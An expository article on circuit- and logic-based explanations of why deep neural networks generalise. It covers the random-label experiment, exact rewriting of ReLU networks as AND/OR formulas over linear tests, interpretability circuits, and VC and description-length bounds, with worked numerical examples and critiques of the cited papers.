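# Circuit and logic explanations of why deep networks generalise

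## What has to be explained, and what is a circuit explanation?

Generalisation is the ability of a trained model to give correct answers on inputs not in its training data. Deep neural networks, the models behind modern image recognition and chatbots, generalise well on many tasks. This is surprising because they often have enough adjustable numbers (parameters, or weights) to store every training answer. According to one family of explanations, training tends to find functions built from a modest number of simple parts, much as an electronic circuit builds complicated behaviour out of a few kinds of logic gate. Researchers use the word "circuit" for several things, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others.

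### Errors, networks and capacity

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. CIFAR10, a standard test collection, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 held-out ones, each in one of ten classes such as cats or trucks. Training error is the fraction of training images that the classifier gets wrong. Test error is the same fraction on held-out images, and it estimates how often the classifier would err on fresh images from the same source. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two accuracies: a classifier with 100% on the training images and 86% on the held-out ones has a gap of 14 points. (A small gap does not make a good classifier. Guessing at random has a gap of about zero.)

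A ReLU network passes its input through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input x, a weight of 2 and a constant of −1, the neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1), so it is off below x = ½ and on above it. Logical descriptions of the network start from these on/off states, because the whole network is a linear function over any region of inputs in which no neuron changes state. In a true/false task, the label is "true" when the final output is at least zero, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label switches. Training usually means gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error on the training data.

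Classical theory tries to bound the gap by measuring how flexible a whole class of classifiers is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they can separate three points (not in a row) in all eight ways, but any four points have some labelling that no line can produce. Counting parameters is a poor substitute. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, and infinite VC dimension. According to the classical theorem, when the VC dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, the gap is probably small too, whichever member of the class training picks.

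Two other quantities describe a single trained network rather than a class. The weight norm measures the total size of the weights, for instance as the square root of the sum of their squares, so weights of 3 and 4 have norm 5. The margin measures how far an output is from changing the label. Doubling the weights of a linear classifier doubles its outputs but changes no labels, so researchers usually divide the output by the norm. An output of 10 with norm 5 and an output of 20 with norm 10 both give a margin of 2.

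### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on real data and then on a copy in which every training image had a random label. They kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so no method trained on them can beat chance accuracy on held-out images, which is 10% on CIFAR10 and 0.1% on ImageNet (about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes). Training on the random labels did not stall, and it took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels.

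| Network and data | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR10 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons, CIFAR10 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 95.20% | 0.11% | 59.80% |

The two kinds of run differ only in their labels. Any quantity that depends solely on the architecture, the number of weights and the training procedure is therefore the same in both, and can't explain why the gap is 14 points in one and 90 in the other. This rules out the VC dimension of the architecture. It also rules out uniform stability, which doesn't depend on the actual labels because it measures the most that the result of training can change when one example changes.

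Gradient descent may reach only a small part of what the architecture can express, but Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why a simple "effective" class does not by itself account for generalisation. If the reachable class were simple in the classical sense, the gap between training and test error would be small even on random labels. Test error there has to be high, so training error would have to be high too, but it was close to zero. An explanation therefore needs an assumption about the data. Snyder and Vishwanath (2019), in *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, call such an assumption "strictly necessary", and it must at least exclude random labels. Their toy example shows how much an assumption about the data can simplify the effective class. An architecture with a VC dimension of about a million, trained on linearly separable points in the plane, almost always ended up as a linear classifier,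 and linear classifiers in the plane have VC dimension 3.

The experiment leaves open any explanation based on quantities measured after training, such as margin, since these can differ between the two runs. It is evidence against the idea that networks generalise mainly because of explicit regularisers, which are additions to training that discourage overfitting. One example is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The small Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on held-out CIFAR10 images with weight decay and random cropping, and 85.75% with neither. Weight decay also did not reliably prevent memorisation. Inception still fitted the random labels with weight decay switched on, though AlexNet failed to converge.

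Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can memorise any labels for n examples with d input numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, chosen so that no two land on the same point, and gives each example its own neuron, which switches on just before that example's position. Because the first example activates one neuron, the second two, and so on, one can set the output weights in order, each correcting the total for its own example without changing the earlier ones. For CIFAR10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to about 102,000 weights, compared with 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

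Real networks need not memorise in this crude way. When the experimenters randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted everything, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks therefore learned the remaining pattern while also storing the exceptions. Even when all the labels are random, networks learn something about the inputs. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks first trained on random labels sometimes did better when they were then trained on a new task with fresh images. Under other conditions they did worse, because their later layers had become too specialised.

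### Gates, formulas and lookup tables

An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. A Boolean circuit connects such gates without loops. The circuit size of a function is the number of gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a restricted circuit, an OR of ANDs, in which each AND combines input variables or their negations.

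Suppose there are ten true/false inputs and the correct label is

x₁ AND (x₂ OR NOT x₃).

This takes three gates. The equivalent DNF formula, (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₃), takes four. A circuit can also compute the function by listing all the inputs with label 1, which are 384 of the 1,024 possible inputs. Each entry is an AND of ten conditions, which takes nine two-input gates. Joining the entries takes 383 ORs, and nine NOTs supply the negations (x₁ is 1 in every entry, so it never needs one). The total is 3,848 gates for the same function. Because the gate count depends on the circuit chosen, the circuit size of a function means the smallest number of gates in any circuit that computes it.

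Suppose a learner is trained on only 80 of the 1,024 inputs, 30 of them with label 1. A lookup table for those 30 takes about 300 gates, fits the training data perfectly and outputs 0 for everything else. It is right on 590 of the 944 unseen inputs, or 62.5%. The three-gate circuit also fits the 80 examples, and it is right on all 944 unseen inputs. In *NN Generalization*, a lecture at MIT, Isola (2024) calls the table a filing cabinet, because each new training example goes into a drawer and implies nothing about any other input.

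Small circuits can almost never fit random labels. With ten inputs and three gates, there are at most (3 × 13²)³ ways to choose and wire the gates, about 130 million, while 80 examples have 2⁸⁰ possible labellings, about 10²⁴. The chance that some three-gate circuit fits a random labelling is therefore below one in a million billion. So circuit size, unlike the VC dimension of an architecture, distinguishes the true labels from the random ones in the random-label experiment, at least when the true labels follow a compact rule.

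The three-gate circuit in the example is right on unseen inputs because it is the rule that produced the labels. If the labels had come from a function that needs thousands of gates, the shortest circuit consistent with 80 examples could easily have been wrong on most of the other inputs. Whether a function has a short circuit also depends on the form the circuit may take. The parity function of ten bits, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, needs 512 ANDs as a DNF formula but only 36 gates as a chain of nine four-gate blocks.

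### Four claims about circuits

Snyder and Vishwanath rewrite a trained ReLU network as a logical circuit, an AND/OR combination of true/false classifiers, the simplest of which are linear. The circuit gives the same label as the network on every input. In one of their examples, a large network on two-dimensional data reduces to an OR of six linear classifiers, a rule that is easy to read. But every fully connected ReLU network can be rewritten this way, including one that has memorised random labels, so the existence of a logical circuit does not explain generalisation. The circuit's length might explain it, if networks that generalise have short circuits and networks that memorise do not.

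A network can be converted into a gate-level circuit by turning every multiplication and addition, carried out at fixed precision, into elementary gates. Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2019), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, did this for networks with 335,114 parameters that classify handwritten digits, and got circuits of 35 to 52 million gates. One of those networks had been trained on scrambled labels, and it compiled as readily as the others. The gate counts mostly reflect how much arithmetic the architecture performs, and they are far larger than the smallest circuit for the same function. Gate-level circuits provide a common format for following individual training examples through the computation and looking for signs of memorising.

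Another research tradition studies the network's internal parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network, made up of features (directions in a layer's activity that respond to something recognisable) and the weights that connect them. Its main example is a family of curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1. These neurons take input from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, through positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. To test this reading, the researchers used it to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this work later spread to language models. There the search for circuits is often automatic, and *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language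 Model Generalization* (2025) describes it as looking for a minimal subgraph responsible for the model's performance on a given task.

A learned circuit of this kind can explain why one network is right on new inputs. If the part that does addition carries out a correct method of adding, it will work on sums that were not in the training data. The circuit does not explain why training produced that part instead of a table of sums. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, where they compare this kind of research to biology and call for a physics of the training process to go with it. It is also uncertain whether the search finds the right parts. Researchers usually test a candidate by replacing the signals outside it and checking that the behaviour survives, but the replacement changes the conditions under which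 the candidate operates. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) documents cases in which the worse of two candidates of equal size gets the better result on the standard scores.

Some learned circuits contain logic. Olah and colleagues found a few that compute AND, OR or XOR (one or the other but not both) over visual features, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts parts of language-model circuits into AND, OR and ADDER gates. These findings describe how components inside a network combine, but they do not show that a short Boolean formula could replace the network.

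The boldest claim is that the function a trained network computes has a small circuit, whether or not anyone can find that circuit among the weights. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) makes this precise for functions with real-valued outputs. It defines C(f, ε) as the size of the smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that approximates the function f to within an error ε, and argues that training a common type of deep network comes close to minimising it. If this is right, and if the rules behind real data also have small circuits, we should expect good accuracy on new inputs. Both conditions need their own evidence. Finding a tidy circuit in a trained network is little evidence for either, because the rest of the network may be doing something complicated, and a network could also compute a very simple function in a tangled and redundant way.

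### The rival accounts

Several other explanations address the same puzzle. Norm-based bounds limit the generalisation gap using the size of the trained weights, usually relative to the margin. According to implicit regularisation accounts, gradient descent tends to reach some perfectly fitting solutions rather than others. For example, Zhang and colleagues show that in linear models that start from zero, it converges to the fitting solution with the smallest norm. According to accounts based on priors over functions, most random settings of a network's weights already compute simple functions, so training starts with a bias towards them. Compression accounts explain generalisation by how few bits are needed to describe the trained network, because a short description has little room for memorised labels.

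## Can a trained network be rewritten exactly as logic?

A fully connected ReLU network can be rewritten exactly as logic, at least if the aim is to reproduce its labels. Snyder and Vishwanath build their logical circuits from linear tests, each of which checks whether a weighted sum of the inputs reaches some threshold. The length of the resulting formula varies enormously from network to network.

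### From ReLUs to ORs and ANDs

A ReLU neuron with input z outputs R(z) = max(0, z). This is the larger of 1·z and 0·z, so the output can be seen as a maximum over two states of the neuron, 1 (on) and 0 (off). If the next layer gives the neuron a negative weight, say −1, the neuron contributes −R(z) to the sum. This is the smaller of −z and 0, so it is a minimum over the same two states. The construction therefore starts by splitting each later weight matrix into its positive and negative entries.

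Take a network with three inputs and three hidden neurons,

N = R(x₁) + R(x₂) − R(x₃) − 1,

which answers "true" when N ≥ 0. Let m₁ and m₂ be the states of the two neurons with positive weights, and t the state of the third. Then

N = max over m₁, m₂ of min over t of (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ − t·x₃ − 1).

For fixed states, the expression in brackets is linear in the inputs. All the nonlinearity has moved into the max and the min.

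A maximum is at least 0 when some option is at least 0, and a minimum is at least 0 when every option is. So N ≥ 0 means that for some choice of m₁ and m₂, the bracket is at least 0 for both values of t. "Some" is an OR and "both" is an AND. There are four choices of m₁ and m₂, but setting both to 0 leads to the test −1 ≥ 0, which always fails. Three clauses remain:

(x₁ ≥ 1 AND x₁ − x₃ ≥ 1)
OR (x₂ ≥ 1 AND x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1)
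OR (x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 AND x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1).

At the input (0.8, 0.6, 0.3) the first two clauses fail, because neither x₁ nor x₂ reaches 1. In the third clause the two sums are 1.4 and 1.1, so both tests pass and the label is "true". The network gives the same label, since N = 0.1. If x₃ rises to 0.5, the second sum drops to 0.9, no clause holds, and the label is "false" (N = −0.1).

The other clauses are needed when some inputs are negative. At (1.5, −0.9, 0.2), the second neuron is off and N = 0.3. The third clause fails because x₁ + x₂ is only 0.6, but the first one holds. At (0.4, 0.3, −0.5), x₁ + x₂ − x₃ is 1.2, which is large enough, but x₁ + x₂ is only 0.7, so the AND fails. This is correct because the third neuron is off and N = −0.3.

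In a deeper network, a first-layer neuron may feed a second-layer neuron through a positive weight, while the second-layer neuron feeds the output through a negative one. A larger contribution from the first neuron then makes the output smaller, so a min has to replace the max. Snyder and Vishwanath handle this by keeping two on/off patterns for the hidden neurons, μ for choices that push the output up and τ for choices that push it down. The two patterns swap roles whenever the computation passes through a negative weight. When every state in μ and τ is fixed, the network becomes a linear function of the input, P(μ, τ, x).

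Their Theorem 1 holds for any depth. For two hidden layers, with μ₂ and τ₂ for the second layer and μ₁ and τ₁ for the first, it reads

N(x) = max over μ₂, min over τ₂, max over μ₁, min over τ₁ of P(μ, τ, x),

and so N(x) ≥ 0 exactly when

OR over μ₂, AND over τ₂, OR over μ₁, AND over τ₁ of [P(μ, τ, x) ≥ 0].

Each further layer adds a max-min pair to the first line and an OR-AND pair to the second. The formula is impractically long in this form because every hidden neuron has one state in μ and another in τ. With h hidden neurons there can be 4ʰ linear tests, or about a trillion for 20 neurons.

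### Why the decision boundary is enough

Theorem 2 cuts the list down. Most combinations of on and off never occur for any input, and of those that do occur, many occur only deep inside the "true" region or deep inside the "false" one. Call an on/off pattern of the whole network a boundary state if the decision boundary passes through the set of inputs that produce it. By Theorem 2, the OR-AND formula still gives the network's label on every input when μ and τ range over the boundary states alone. (A network that gives every input the same label has no boundary, and needs no formula.)

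This is plausible because the label depends only on which side of the boundary an input falls. The boundary is made of flat pieces, and a pattern whose region it never enters contributes no piece. The proof takes a few more steps. Let σ(x) be the pattern that the input x actually produces. Snyder and Vishwanath first show that σ(x) is the best possible choice for both players, so to speak: for any patterns μ and τ,

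P(μ, σ(x), x) ≤ N(x) ≤ P(σ(x), τ, x).

If N(x) ≥ 0, choosing μ = σ(x) in the OR makes every test inside the AND pass. If N(x) is negative, the test with τ = σ(x) fails for every μ. So μ only needs to range over patterns that occur on the "true" side, and τ over patterns that occur on the "false" side. The last step uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities, to show that patterns lying entirely on one side are redundant, because whenever such a pattern would make the formula true, some boundary state does too.

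However, the max-min over boundary states no longer equals N(x). It has the right sign but usually the wrong magnitude, which doesn't affect classification because the class depends only on the sign.

Six of the eight patterns in the worked example are boundary states. The other two have both x₁ and x₂ off, where N is at most −1, and they correspond to the clause eliminated by hand. If the inputs are pixel brightnesses that are always positive, all three neurons are on for every input, so there is only one boundary state and the formula reduces to the single test x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1. On such inputs the network is a linear classifier, although you couldn't tell this from its architecture.

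### Nine networks in the plane

Snyder and Vishwanath studied how training changes these boundaries using points in the plane, where the boundaries can be drawn. They trained three networks of increasing size on three datasets of increasing difficulty, with no weight decay or other explicit regulariser. The first dataset was linearly separable, meaning a straight line divides the two classes. They then plotted the line or curve where each neuron switches between on and off.

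The largest of these three architectures has nine hidden layers and a huge VC dimension, yet it became a linear classifier when trained on separable data. It could also have fit the same data with crooked boundaries. It learned such boundaries when the experimenters added noisy points, and still classified all the original points correctly.

A decision boundary can bend only where it crosses a neuron's switching line. The plots also show that most switching lines in the trained networks did not cross the boundary or each other, and instead lay in nested shells roughly parallel to it. Adding layers added shells, and the switching lines moved away from the boundary during training. Neurons arranged like this carry largely redundant information. If k nested lines never cross, they divide the plane into only k + 1 regions, whereas k independent on/off switches could in principle produce 2ᵏ patterns.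 So the larger network computes a function with more linear pieces, but its decision boundary is not necessarily more complicated.

The counts in the paper's appendix support this for two of the datasets. Each cell below shows how many of all the on/off patterns found are boundary states.

| Network | Separable data | Middle dataset | Hardest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden layers, 107 parameters | 1 of 36 | 10 of 121 | 38 of 247 |
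| 9 hidden layers, 1,743 parameters | 2 of 167 | 6 of 622 | 144 of 2,884 |

On the middle dataset the bigger network has five times as many patterns in total and fewer at the boundary. This is the network that reduces to an OR of six linear classifiers. Theorem 2 allows up to 6 × 6 = 36 tests for six boundary states, but the algorithm merges patterns that differ only in neurons that make no difference, and six tests were left. An OR of six linear tests is false only for points that fail all six, so the "false" region is a convex shape with at most six sides, and one can take in the whole classifier at a glance. (The paper's caption contrasts this with about 700,000 network parameters. According to its own appendix the network has 1,743 parameters, and 700,000 is its VC dimension. The simplification is real, but less dramatic than the caption suggests.)

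The results are less encouraging on the hardest dataset, where the large network has 144 boundary states against 38 for the small one. Its formula could need up to 144² = 20,736 tests, about twelve times the number of weights. Size did make the classifier more complicated in this case, but with only one network per cell, we can't tell whether this is typical of harder data or bad luck. Snyder and Vishwanath use the size of the formula to bound the generalisation gap, so their bound can only be as good as these counts.

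Sarussi, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *Towards Understanding Learning in Neural Networks with Linear Teachers*, studied the straight-line result for networks with one hidden layer and leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero. Their networks have a group of neurons with positive output weights and an equally large group with negative ones. If all the positive neurons have nearly the same input weights w, and all the negative ones nearly the same input weights u, the network's label agrees with that of the linear classifier (w − u)·x except in a thin wedge around the boundary. The wedge narrows as the weights within each group become more similar. If they are identical, the output is proportional to the difference between two leaky ReLUs, one applied to w·x and the other to u·x. Because a leaky ReLU always increases, this difference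 has the same sign as w·x − u·x. With plain ReLUs, both terms are zero wherever w·x and u·x are both negative, so the argument fails, and the result is false for them.

Whether the neurons cluster depends on the size of the initial weights. In an experiment by Sarussi and colleagues with 100 neurons and separable data, initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.001 led to two tight clusters and a straight boundary, while a standard deviation of 30 led to no clusters and a visibly non-linear boundary. Snyder and Vishwanath used a standard deviation of 0.05 throughout, so their observation that networks of any architecture become linear on linear data should be limited to training that starts from small weights.

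### Handwritten digits

Two-dimensional pictures are an easy test. Snyder and Vishwanath also applied the method to MNIST, a standard dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained networks to answer "false" for the digits 0–4 and "true" for 5–9, then extracted the logical circuit. To interpret the circuit, they ran images through each of its true/false sub-formulas, or intermediate classifiers, and recorded which digits each one accepted.

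Single digits appeared as intermediate steps in almost every circuit, although the training labels didn't identify individual digits. In the clearest example, a network with 98% training and 94% validation accuracy, the top of the circuit can be described in ordinary English as a combination of rules about particular digits. This has limited significance because images of the same digit resemble each other, so a rule made of a few flat cuts tends to deal with one digit at a time, whatever produced it. Some circuits also reached their answers in odd ways. One contained a classifier that was nearly right but got many of the sevens wrong. The circuit corrected this with an OR, using a classifier that accepted sevens and, for unknown reasons, zeros, and then needed an AND with another classifier to exclude the zeros.

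The most interesting case is a badly overfitted network trained on only 1,000 images, which scored 100% on those images and 78% on test images. Near the output of its circuit, an intermediate classifier meant to separate fours from the digits 5–9 wrongly accepted 9% of the training fours and 48% of the test fours. A second classifier, meant to reject fours, had memorised the training fours instead of learning to recognise fours in general. Together, the two classifiers accepted none of the training fours but 45% of the test fours, which accounted for most of the network's test errors.

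So the researchers replaced the memorising classifier in the circuit with a new network, which they trained on about 250 of the same training images to output "false" for fours and "true" for 5–9. The share of test fours wrongly accepted fell from 45% to 9%, and test accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.83.

This is a neat demonstration that a logical description can localise a failure to generalise, but it is weak evidence about networks in general. It concerns one network, which the authors say anyone would normally discard and retrain. They found the faulty part by comparing its behaviour on training and test images, so the test set used to measure the improvement had already guided the repair. The replacement also learned from information that the original never had, namely which images were fours. The authors did not compare their repair with a cruder fix, such as leaving the circuit alone and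 adding a four-detector to the final output.

The appendix is frank about how the digit circuits came about, and the details matter for how much weight they can bear:

- To list the boundary states, the method evaluates the network on a grid of inputs. MNIST images have 784 pixels, which puts a grid out of the question. The authors therefore inserted an extra linear layer of only 4 to 6 units before the first hidden layer and searched over the values of those units. With 20 grid points per unit, six units already mean 64 million points. Every circuit they show comes from a network that squeezes each image into at most six numbers, and nobody has checked whether networks without this bottleneck have similar ones.
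- A grid can miss a pattern that occupies only a sliver between grid points. The theorem is exact given the full list of boundary states, and the search does not guarantee a full list. In a two-dimensional check, the formula's label matched the network's everywhere on the plot.
- There were 21 runs, because the code was slow. The circuits differed from run to run, at least slightly.
- The authors first tried to separate just a few digits, and found those circuits too trivial to be interesting. Of the later ones, they chose what to show mainly by "whether they could fit on a page cleanly". The published diagrams are selected parts of the circuits, mostly the parts nearest the output.

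The last point most weakens the case that networks learn compact logic, because if only compact circuits are published, their compactness is not evidence for it.

### What is an exact rewriting worth?

*Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions* proves that every piecewise-linear function is a max-min of its own linear pieces, and that any max-min of linear functions is piecewise linear. So any network that computes a piecewise-linear function has an exact OR-AND formula, even if its weights are random or it has memorised its training data. An exact formula can therefore help explain generalisation only if it is short or its parts are meaningful.

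Other exact translations run into the same problem. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, convert a network into a tree with one level for each neuron. Each branching point tests whether that neuron is on, and each leaf gives the linear formula for the resulting pattern of on and off neurons. The number of nodes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With 96 hidden neurons, there could be up to 2⁹⁶ patterns, or about 8 × 10²⁸, although far fewer occur in practice. Each test also combines many inputs. Monke and colleagues concede that the trees may be too complex to understand, and use them mainly to calculate how much each input matters.

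A more elegant translation replaces Boolean logic with Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values run from 0 to 1. NOT x is 1 − x, x OR y is min(1, x + y), and x AND y is max(0, x + y − 1). These match the Boolean operations when x and y are 0 or 1. Like ReLU neurons, they are sums with a cut-off. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) shows that ReLU networks with whole-number weights, and with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, correspond exactly to formulas in this logic, so the formula reproduces the network's output and not just its label. Richer versions of the logic cover fractional and real weights. For example, a neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1, cut off below 0 and above 1, is the formula x₁ AND (x₃ AND NOT x₂). With x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.3 and x₃ = 0.8, the neuron and the formula both give 0.4.

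The method extracts a formula for each neuron and then plugs the formulas into one another, layer by layer. This can give much shorter formulas than older methods that start from the function the whole network computes. But a single neuron's formula is only guaranteed to have at most 2ᵐ − 1 variable occurrences, where m is the sum of the absolute values of its weights and constant-free coefficients. For m = 20, the bound is about a million.

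 (The constant that the neuron adds does not count towards m.)

A network's formula may also be long because the network computes its function in a roundabout way. R(1 − R(1 − x)) needs two hidden layers and R(x) − R(x − 1) needs only one, but both replace values of x below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, two ReLU networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of the logic can turn one network's formula into the other's in finitely many steps. In principle, one can therefore simplify a tangled network by algebra, much as engineers simplify switching circuits, but the theorem does not provide a quick way to find the shortest sequence of steps.

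### Shorter rules that are not exact

Most later work gives up exactness so that the result is readable, or at least so that the method works on larger models. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, converted whole language models, trained to classify short texts, into circuits of true/false features, logic gates and small integer votes. On a task of labelling tweets by emotion, the circuit made from the model DistilGPT2 was right 67.7% of the time, against 74.7% for the network. A simple classifier that adds up a score for each word fragment and ignores their order got 64.0%, so the circuit recovered about a third of the network's advantage over it. A variant that also expressed the network's attention step (which picks the words to combine) as learned rules got 56.4%, worse than the simple classifier. Li and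 colleagues fitted the circuits only to examples that the network classified correctly, which is sensible engineering but makes the circuits less faithful to the network.

Short rules can also look simpler than they are when their terms are complex. *J-Miner* (2026) recovers compact rules from language-model classifiers, but the rules combine events inside the model, and most of the predictive signal comes from internal activations that do not correspond to literal words. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) builds its rules from neurons that exceed a threshold. For each class, it lists every distinct on/off pattern that the examples produce and joins the patterns with OR. Before simplification, the result is close to a lookup table over neurons instead of inputs. Snyder and Vishwanath's linear tests have the advantage here because each refers directly to the input.

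The cleanest check is to train a network on data from a known formula and try to recover the formula from the network. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) does this with random Boolean formulas that combine inputs in pairs. Using only the first layer's weights, the researchers guessed that two inputs were paired when the absolute values of their weights were most strongly correlated. When the network had enough training data to generalise fairly well, this method almost always identified every pair in the formula. But it requires knowing beforehand that the formula consists of pairs, and nobody knows the form of the rules behind photographs or text.

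Even for Boolean functions, the recovered logic need not be unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found many circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, shows that most versions of the problem of checking a proposed rule against a network are co-NP-complete. One counterexample refutes a rule, but no efficient general method can confirm that there are none unless P = NP.

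The most direct evidence linking short logic to generalisation comes from transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The translation is exact if a normalisation step in the network can be replaced with a linear one, but the resulting program is exponentially large. They then deleted every part they could while the program still matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. This often left a short, readable program, such as one that counts symbols to find the majority, when the model worked on longer inputs than those in training, but not when the model failed on them.

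Both kinds of model could be rewritten exactly here, and they differed only in whether a short version could be found. However, Huang and colleagues also found that the linear replacement tends to work for the models that generalise to longer inputs, so some of the failures may reflect a bad fit between the method and the network rather than the absence of a short program.

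## Does a short logical description guarantee accuracy on new data?

A short description of a classifier guarantees some accuracy on new data, provided the description language was fixed before anyone looked at the training set. Snyder and Vishwanath's bound for logical circuits does not meet this condition. The flaw is serious, but it can be repaired with tolerable drawbacks.

### Counting what a formula can do

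Snyder and Vishwanath take the OR-AND formula of a trained network, keep its shape, and let its weights vary freely. A theorem that Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995 limits the VC dimension of the resulting class:

VC dimension ≤ 2k log₂(8eds).

Here k is the number of adjustable weights in the formula, s is the number of linear tests, and e is about 2.718. Each test is linear in the input but polynomial in the weights, because a weight in one layer multiplies the output of the previous layer. The polynomial has degree d, which is at most the depth of the network.

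The proof counts sign patterns. With m inputs there are ms inequalities in the k weights, and the labels depend only on which of them hold. By a standard result, ms polynomials of degree d in k variables have at most (8edsm/k)ᵏ sign patterns. Labelling m points in every way requires 2ᵐ patterns, so m can't exceed k log₂(8edsm/k). Writing t for m/k, we get t ≤ log₂(8eds) + log₂ t. If t were larger than 2 log₂(8eds), which is always more than 8, then t would have to be less than 2 log₂ t. That is impossible, because t < 2 log₂ t holds only for t between 2 and 4. So m is at most 2k log₂(8eds).

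Doubling the number of tests, s, adds only 2k to the total because s is inside the logarithm, whereas doubling the number of weights, k, doubles the total. Snyder and Vishwanath therefore shrink the network first. They count neurons that always switch together at the decision boundary as one, and remove any layer with only one effective neuron. They set s to the square of the number of boundary states, since μ and τ each range over those states.

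The simplest case is a straight line in the plane. Two numbers fix it, for instance its slope and intercept, so k = 2 and s = d = 1. The measure is 4 log₂(8e), or about 17.8. (The true VC dimension of straight lines is 3, so even here the measure is six times too high.) This is the 18 in the top row of the paper's results for its nine networks:

| Network | Parameters | Bound from architecture alone | Separable data | Middle dataset | Hardest dataset |
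|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden layers | 107 | 8,400 | 18 | 380 | 1,870 |
| 6 hidden layers | 517 | 101,000 | 74 | 252 | 806 |
| 9 hidden layers | 1,743 | 710,000 | 74 | 335 | about 22,000 |

Both kinds of bound use the same theorem. The architecture bound must allow for every combination of neuron states that some choice of weights could produce, while the Boolean measure counts only the states that occur at the trained network's boundary.

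Snyder and Vishwanath bound the generalisation gap by √(capacity/m), ignoring constants, where m is the number of training examples. By this estimate, keeping the gap below 10 percentage points takes 100 examples per unit of capacity. The nine-layer network would need 7,400 examples on separable data and 33,500 on the middle dataset, compared with 71 million under the architecture bound.

The paper describes its bounds as "extremely robust to increasing depth". Results on the first two datasets support this, but on the hardest one the measure falls from 1,870 to 806 and then jumps to about 22,000. (The table prints "22.000", but with 144² = 20,736 tests the formula can't give 22.) This value implies that the nine-layer formula has at least 500 adjustable weights, so merging neurons removed at most about 70% of the original 1,743. The jump may be due to an unlucky run, but it occurs in the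 deepest network on the hardest dataset, where robustness would matter most.

### A class chosen after the fact

The theorem behind any VC bound applies to a class of classifiers fixed before the sample is drawn. Snyder and Vishwanath choose the class by looking at the trained network, which depends on the sample.

The bound can fail if the class is chosen after seeing the trained network. Take an image network that has memorised random labels, and define a class containing only that network. A class with one member can't give even a single point both labels, so its VC dimension is 0. The bound would then put the gap between training and test accuracy at about zero, when it is actually 90 percentage points. Snyder and Vishwanath's class is far less contrived, since it fixes only the shape of the formula, but the same objection applies. They concede that the bound covers the trained network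 only if the class is "implied in advance", and describe their measure for a single network as informal.

One way to repair the bound is to prove that training on a given kind of data always produces a network in a certain class. If every network trained on separable data became a linear classifier, we could use that class from the start and the bound would be valid. But Snyder and Vishwanath only observed this in a few networks, and the proofs for networks with one hidden layer apply only under special conditions, such as small initial weights.

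The other repair is to list all the possible descriptions beforehand and charge for picking one. Suppose a classifier has true error ε. The chance that it gets m random examples right is (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Now allow a total failure probability of δ, and give each classifier with a B-bit description a share δ × 2⁻ᴮ of it. If no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training data satisfies

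ε ≤ (B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

This holds for all the descriptions at once, so it doesn't matter how training chose among them.

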